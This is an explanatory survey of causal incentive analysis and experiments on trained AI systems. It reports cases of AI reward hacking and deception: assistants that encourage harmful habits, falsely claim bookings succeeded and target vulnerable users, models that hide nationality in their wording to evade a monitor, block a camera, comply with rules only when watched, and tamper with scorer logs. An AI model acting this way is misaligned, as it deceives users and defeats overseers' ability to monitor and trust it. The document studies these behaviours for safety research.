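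The prediction can change a great deal if a player accepts slightly less than the best available payoff. In the earlier flattery game, the assistant flatters one time in three at equilibrium and the user checks the plan half the time. Suppose the user accepts any policy within half a point of the best available payoff, while the assistant still responds optimally. The user must still check half the time, because otherwise the assistant would either always be candid or always flatter, and the user would fall more than half a point short of the best payoff. But the assistant can now flatter at any rate from zero to two times in three.

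| How often the assistant flatters | User's payoff from checking half the time | Best payoff the user could get |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.5 | 4 |
| One time in three | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Two times in three | 1.83 | 2.33 |

A model of a perfectly rational user predicts only the middle row. If the user is slightly careless, the model no longer determines whether flattery is rare or common.

Games with rational players can have the same problem. In this invented example, an assistant writes either a full explanation or a reassuring summary of its work, and an overseer either reads closely or skims. The assistant's payoff is listed first.

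| | Overseer reads closely | Overseer skims |
|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| Reassuring summary | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

Full explanations with close reading form one equilibrium, summaries with skimming form another, and in a third both players choose at random. Whether the assistant gains by switching to a reassuring summary depends on which equilibrium the players are in. Hammond and colleagues therefore ask causal questions about all the equilibria together, such as whether a change would raise a player's payoff in *every* equilibrium. A safety claim should usually take this form, unless the developer has evidence about which equilibrium the players will reach. The analyst also needs to check that the chosen relations allow at least one outcome, because otherwise any claim about every outcome is trivially true.

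The modeller also has to specify what the human wants, and feedback is an imperfect guide to it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine what people value for itself with what they value as a means to something else. For example, a rater might reward citations because they believe citations make answers more accurate. A modeller who took those ratings as the rater's utility would predict that the rater is content with irrelevant citations, but an actual rater who noticed that the citations were irrelevant would start to rate differently.

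### Carey's assessment

Carey (2024) acknowledged that the incentive concepts had found little practical use. His examples were the behavioural test of intention in language models, Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender, and proposals to use the concepts to measure manipulation and audit AI systems. He suggested that one obstacle is that designers lack the necessary knowledge. To apply a path-specific objective to a recommender, a designer needs either the system's own causal model of how it manipulates users or a model of how users' preferences would develop naturally. Most leading systems did not use explicit causal models, and data on users can be expensive.

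The criteria also show only whether an incentive is present, not how strong it is. In the earlier example, the persuasive answer added 0.4 to the rating through its effect on the rater's opinion. If it had added only 0.001, the incentive would still be present and the graph would be the same, but a developer deciding what to fix first would want to tell the two cases apart.

The strength of an incentive is difficult to measure because response, instrumental control and impact incentives all rely on nested counterfactuals, which experiments can't in general identify. Carey thinks graphs can still be used to rule incentives out, since that requires no estimates. To measure strength, researchers would have to add independence assumptions or find definitions that are easier to test.

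He advises starting from a safety problem and using incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts and then looking for applications. He gives the example of getting an AI system to explain its decisions. A response incentive could identify which observations influence an optimal decision, but not how much each one matters. Incentive concepts also don't address whether the system is *able* to report its reasons, even if it would gain by doing so.

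### What a robust agent has to know

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. They argue that this answers doubts about whether causal definitions of intent, deception and incentives are practical, because the necessary model can be extracted from the agent even if it is hard to obtain otherwise.

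The extraction finds the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a medical system guesses whether a patient is infected and earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. An experimenter tells it that a fraction q of the patients on a ward received drug A and that the rest have no infection. If the drug leaves a proportion p of patients infected, the chance of infection on the ward is qp, so an optimal system guesses "infected" when qp is above 1/2. If it switches to that guess at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. If the switch for drug B comes at q = 0.833, then p is 0.6 for that drug. The experimenter can therefore infer from the system's guesses that the choice of drug affects infection, and by how much.

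The theorem generalises this to every variable that affects the utility, including those the agent can't observe. It covers *local interventions*, which change a variable without reference to any other (for example, by fixing, shifting or reversing its value), and random mixtures of them. For almost all models that meet the assumptions, the optimal policies under all these changes determine the model's arrows and probabilities. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong and weak arrows may be missing. For small losses of utility, the error grows in proportion to the loss. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies under these changes.

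The proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the rest of the environment, as when a system classifies images. This excludes the cases that matter most for influence, in which the decision affects a person's opinion and that opinion affects the reward. Without such a path, the graphical criterion already rules out an instrumental control incentive on the opinion. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions that do affect the environment, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

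Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that act repeatedly and change their surroundings. They consider goals made of up to n steps in sequence, and an agent whose chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. By asking the agent to choose between pairs of goals, an experimenter can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

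√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and at most about 0.01 if it can handle goals of 5,001. So an agent competent at very long tasks must contain an accurate model, even if it often fails. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act randomly, though random behaviour makes the estimate less accurate.

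These later results have their own gaps. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not contain such a model, so a developer who makes a system short-sighted to prevent tampering can't count on extracting one. The recovered model also gives only the probability of each next state as a whole. If a state includes both a user's opinion and a click, the model doesn't show whether the opinion caused the click or the post caused both. Whether the system has an incentive to influence the opinion depends on which is true.

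Carey has two reservations about the 2024 theorem. First, real systems don't respond well to every change in their environment, so they may lack parts of the causal model that an analysis needs. Systems have become much more general since he wrote, but competence at many tasks is still weaker than the theorem's condition, which covers local changes to every variable in the environment. Second, a system can have causal knowledge that its developers can't easily read or modify, because it is spread across a very large number of weights. The proofs give a procedure for extracting the model by querying the agent's policy, but it may need very many queries about carefully constructed changes.

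Carey also points out that the theorem concerns models of interventions. A model that correctly predicts the effect of every intervention may still not determine the nested counterfactuals that define the strength of an incentive. Extracting a model from a capable system could therefore help an analyst draw the graph, but wouldn't be enough to measure the incentives in it.

### Incentives outside the decision problem

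An incentive can affect a system's choice only if it is part of the problem the system is solving, whatever the system knows. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* proves that if two incentive schemes leave an agent with the same available actions and payoffs, its optimal action is the same under both. The paper calls this result trivial but useful for diagnosis. A scheme can still change behaviour by changing what the agent believes, as when a prompt promises a bonus. In the paper's test of two language models, such promises had no detectable effect on success, whereas giving the models more resources for hard tasks did.

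The proposition helps to identify when an incentive applies. If developers collect star ratings after release but never train on them, the ratings create no training incentive, even though the assistant still changes users' opinions and users still rate it. An assistant that learned to pursue stars in earlier training might flatter users anyway. Removing the reward after release would not remove that motive, so the developers would have to change the objective and retrain the assistant.

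## Experiments on trained models

Several groups have trained language models on tasks where influencing the feedback increases the reward, so their results can be compared with predictions drawn from a diagram. In all of these experiments, programs or other language models stood in for people. The results are therefore better evidence about training than about how real users respond.

### Assistants that learn to please simulated users

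*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training. Another language model played the user and rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as "thumbs up" and the worst-rated sixteenth as "thumbs down". They trained the assistant to give replies more like those in the first group and less like those in the second, then repeated the cycle with the new assistant.

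| Setting | What the simulated user rates highly | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Help with a booking | News that the booking succeeded, although the booking tool always fails | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | The conversation after taking the risk and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
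| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

When every simulated user rated this way, harmful behaviour appeared within a few training cycles. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned it too.

A diagram predicts the direction of these changes, because in each setting a path runs from the answer to the rating, and harmful answers get higher ratings through it. The paths differ between settings, and in the booking task the path runs through the user's false belief that they have a ticket. A path-specific objective might work there, because the lie would not raise the rating if training scored it as if the user still knew about the error.

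In the therapy and political settings, the user wants approval before the assistant responds. The assistant doesn't have to change the user's opinions, so it would still be rewarded for encouragement if those opinions were held fixed. The earlier flattery example had a similar variant, in which eager users enjoyed a warm tone. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than tampering, because the assistant exploits flaws in how users rate responses and does not change the users in a lasting way.

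### Targeting vulnerable users

Many real users would not thank a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, and in another version of the therapy setting, only some simulated users did. The assistant saw notes that described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

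The diagram predicts this targeting too, provided it includes an arrow from the notes to the answer. The best policy then chooses separately for each type of user. With invented ratings:

| Policy | Vulnerable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give sound advice | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Always encourage the habit | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourage vulnerable users only | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

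Targeting remains the best policy no matter how few users are vulnerable, but the diagram doesn't show whether training will find an improvement as small as 0.1. The training method may have helped, because it learned from the best-rated conversations rather than the average. If the assistant encouraged every vulnerable user in this example, those users would supply 2% of the conversations but nearly a third of the thumbs up.

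Williams and colleagues also varied the clues, with half of the users vulnerable:

- When favourite colour was the only difference between the two groups, the assistant learned to target users who liked red. It learned this faster than when the notes called users gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" made the model more careful, so it tried harmful answers less often. A diagram of the task would not predict the difference in speed, because both clues identify the vulnerable users.
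- When both groups opened their conversations identically, the assistant had to work out who was vulnerable from later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others. Hiding personal notes from an assistant is therefore not a reliable remedy, and its mistakes can harm people who were not vulnerable.

### Attempts to fix the training

Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though in the therapy setting they improved the model's results on public tests for flattery and toxicity. These tests were a poor guide to harmful behaviour even without safety examples, since a model that targeted only 2% of users got the same scores as the model before training.

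The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried giving this judge written principles, having it use a five-point scale, and training the assistant against the conversations the judge rejected. These filters often reduced harm, but none worked best in every case.

In the booking task, filtering stopped the assistant from claiming success, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead. For example, it asked a user whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. Ward and colleagues' diagram of a rater with a helper predicts this kind of result, because a harmful answer still earns reward if the judge doesn't recognise the harm.

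The therapy and political settings are harder to explain with a diagram. The judge removed much of the harmful material in these settings, yet the assistant still learned to behave harmfully from borderline conversations that the judge had passed. The diagram can show that borderline answers earn reward, but not that rewarding them will lead a model to produce worse ones.

When asked to reason before answering, the trained model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Williams and colleagues were unsure whether this reasoning reflected how the model reached its answers, so reading it did not establish the model's motives either.

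The experiments did not include real users, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult. The paper instead cites a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead the people who rate them on factual and coding questions. This finding supports the paper's general claim about manipulation, but not its claim about targeting, because a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it.

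### MONA: removing later rewards from the objective

*MONA*, from Google DeepMind, changes which rewards count towards an action. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and all the rewards that follow:

r_i + γ r_{i+1} + γ² r_{i+2} + …

Here γ sets how much later rewards count. MONA credits the action only with

r^I_i + r^A_i,

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval. The overseer bases this approval on how useful the action seems for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.

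The action still affects later states, but no arrow leads from those states to the quantity that trains the action, which cuts the path action → later state → later reward. The paper uses Everitt and colleagues' criterion to show that a MONA agent has control incentives only on the current step's state, reward and approval, whereas an ordinary agent also has them on every later state and reward. The recommender rewarded for predicted clicks is a special case with approval but no reward from the environment.

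The paper tests the method on a programming task in which a model first writes tests and then writes code to pass them. One score covers whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they are thorough. Another covers how many of these tests the code passes. With invented scores:

| Tests the model writes | Score for the tests | Score for the code | Ordinary credit for writing these tests | MONA credit |
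|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

An ordinary agent does better by writing trivial tests. MONA removes that advantage but does not reward thorough tests more. In a case like this, the result depends partly on what the model tended to write before training.

### Results in three environments

In each environment, the researchers used the same scoring for ordinary training and MONA and changed only how far back rewards could be credited to earlier actions.

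| Environment | Possible trick | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write trivial tests, then code that passes them | Higher training score, but worse on hidden tests | Lower training score, but better on hidden tests |
| Loan decisions | Hide the applicant's nationality in a summary, then use it | Scores higher than is possible without using nationality | Scores about as well as is possible without it |
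| Camera grid | Block a camera, then push two boxes into a hole | Blocks the camera | Pushes in one box, as intended |

The programming and loan experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In the loan task, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

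The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through tone. In one example, it described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. To check that nationality caused the decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed about the same.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. A diagram with this reward would predict that the model mentions nationality openly, but the model still hid the information in its wording. The paper suggests that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, so it rarely tried doing so and rarely received the higher reward.

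In the camera grid, an agent earns one point for each box it pushes into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With accurate approval, optimising one step ahead was enough to produce the intended behaviour, and agents that optimised much further ahead blocked the camera. When the approval contained random errors, the agent had to optimise further ahead to solve the task, but some settings still gave good performance without tampering.

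### What MONA costs and leaves open

MONA agents score lower on the reward that ordinary training maximises. This was harmless in the loan task, where ordinary agents earned the extra points by using nationality, and helpful in the programming task. It would be a loss if the reward were accurate and the best strategy were one the overseer could not understand. The paper gives the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled expert players and turned out to be brilliant. The paper advises against using MONA for the systems of its time and presents it as preparation for much more capable ones.

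The benefit also depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In another version of the loan task, a frozen model made the loan decision from each summary, and the result served as the summary's approval. The model being trained learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model used this information in its decisions. A diagram predicts this if it includes the path summary → frozen model's decision → result → approval. The paper warns that a prediction market could have the same flaw. Traders who noticed the hidden information would forecast a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it was likely to succeed.

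MONA is not designed to prevent single-step tricks, so the agent can still gain by persuading the overseer that an action is a good idea. In the programming task, the agent could write code that simply returns the answers its tests expect. In the therapy experiment, simulated users rated a single reply, so MONA would not have removed the assistant's incentive to encourage their habits. Designers can choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge, but that does not help if one short reply can mislead the overseer.

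Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, repackaged the public code for the camera grid and studied approval from a learned model. Heath also re-examined the original project's released data, in which a neural network with ordinary training tampered 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time, compared with 0% and 99.9% with MONA. These figures confirm the original team's report but are not an independent training result.

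In Heath's own experiments, one classifier estimated the probability of intended behaviour and another the probability of tampering. Heath used the difference between the two as the approval signal. The best run had no tampering, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that usually fails at the task has had little chance to discover tampering, so this result doesn't show that learned approval is safe.

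### Steering a model with a message

Some experiments use game models more directly. *Attaining Human's Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considers games with several equilibria, one of which the human prefers. It proposes fixing the AI system's policy in advance so that the other players respond in the way the human wants. For language models, however, it does this by searching for a helpful message to put in the prompt, without retraining the models.

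In a simulated negotiation, a buyer with such a message paid about 40 units for an item, close to the seller's cost, compared with 46 without it. In a version of the earlier "banana" test, a helper model withheld proper answers until the user said the word. The learned message raised the answers' average quality score from GPT-4 from 4.1 to 7.3, but a message written by hand raised it to 7.4.

The game model assumes that the intervention sets a policy, but a prompt might not do that. In the published example of success, the helper answers the question but keeps hinting at a yellow fruit.

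### Training a monitor alongside the agent

The judge in Williams and colleagues' experiments stayed the same while the assistant learned how to get past it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, instead train the monitor as a second player. The agent's ordinary reward depends only on what an evaluator sees, such as the final answer. The monitor sees the full record of the agent's actions and can accuse it of deception. A third model, the verifier, gives each accusation a score V, which is positive if the record supports it and negative if it does not. The two players' payoffs are

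agent: R − λV, monitor: V,

where R is the ordinary reward and λ sets the size of the penalty. In practice, a negative V lowers the monitor's payoff but does not give the agent a bonus. Li and colleagues prove that if the verifier is accurate enough and the penalty outweighs what deception gains, the agent is honest at every equilibrium in which the monitor responds optimally to whatever the agent does.

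The experiments involved training three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In a role-playing task, agents were supposed to admit hidden mistakes or motives. In question-answering and shopping tasks, they could use forbidden tools. Each safeguard had to correct an agent that had already learned to cheat. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, the largest model.

| Training | Deceptive answers in role-play | Questions answered using the forbidden tool | Questions answered correctly without it | Successful purchases without forbidden tools |
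|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 30.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed monitor that gives a verdict | 80.1% | 37.0% | 35.1% | 76.6% |
| Fixed monitor that writes a critique | 96.6% | 24.8% | 37.6% | 80.5% |
| Monitor trained with the agent | 7.2% | 0% | 47.4% | 85.9% |

A monitor with only 3 billion parameters did about as well once it had adapted. Fixed monitors caught simple deception early in training, but agents then found wording that got past them, and training reinforced that wording. A game model predicts this evasion. Both fixed monitors also left this agent more deceptive in role-play than training on the task reward alone did, and the reason for that is less obvious.

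The proof limits how wrong the verifier may be on every input, but the experiments measured average error rates. One verifier rejected 24% of valid accusations, which put its estimated error just inside the limit. If the agent found even one type of deception that the verifier always missed, the proof would no longer apply. The results also come from small models in tasks where the monitor could see everything that mattered.

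### Compliance that depends on being watched

A model may also learn to follow a rule only when someone is watching. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Training Natural Schemers*, using Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. They first trained it to value helping as many people as possible over time, to treat rules as means to an end, and to understand how oversight works. This training included no examples of the model behaving differently when unobserved.

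They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to follow company policies that conflicted with helping the user. For example, a sales assistant had to recommend a paid plan to people who needed only the free one. The model could find out whether anyone was monitoring a session, and every training session was monitored. The table shows how often the model followed the policy when monitored minus how often it did so when unmonitored, in percentage points.

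| Task | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend the paid plan | 10 | 95 |
| Withhold help on sensitive topics | 18 | 43 |
| Give free users less thorough coding help | 1 | 61 |

Training contained no unwatched sessions, so a model that always followed the policy would have earned exactly as much reward as one that followed it only when watched. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about honest systems and evaluation simulators describes a similar tie. A diagram of the training task shows that both behaviours are optimal, but not which one the model will learn.

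In this experiment, the model's earlier traits seem to be why it learned to depend on monitoring. A control model without those traits did not learn this in two of the three tasks. In the third, it did to some extent, but its reasoning was mostly about following the policy.

The result shows that a reward can preserve and strengthen this behaviour, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce it. The researchers chose the traits with this outcome in mind, and used versions of the tasks that brought out strategic reasoning about oversight. The behaviour carried over between the three tasks, but not to a separate test involving self-preservation. The experiment worked fully on one other model and partly on a second, but failed on the Nemotron models.

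### Agents that investigated their scorer

Developers have also seen tampering outside experiments designed to produce it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated with help from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unsanctioned message board. They found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheating, sometimes by tampering with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the agents' motive was to understand how the scorer worked.

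A diagram with the path action → scorer → score would predict that an agent has an interest in influencing the scorer. But the usual diagrams assume that the agent already knows how its score is calculated. These agents had to find out, so a model of their behaviour would need to include their beliefs about the scorer, as Foxabbott and colleagues' games include the beliefs of players who disagree about the rules.

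The incident happened during a test, so it shows what trained agents did when they expected to be scored, but not whether their interest in the score came from earlier training or from the task instructions.

It also shows a weakness in oversight that relies on records. The same summary reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Li and colleagues' monitor and verifier both judge an agent by the record of its actions, and their proof does not cover an agent that can falsify that record.
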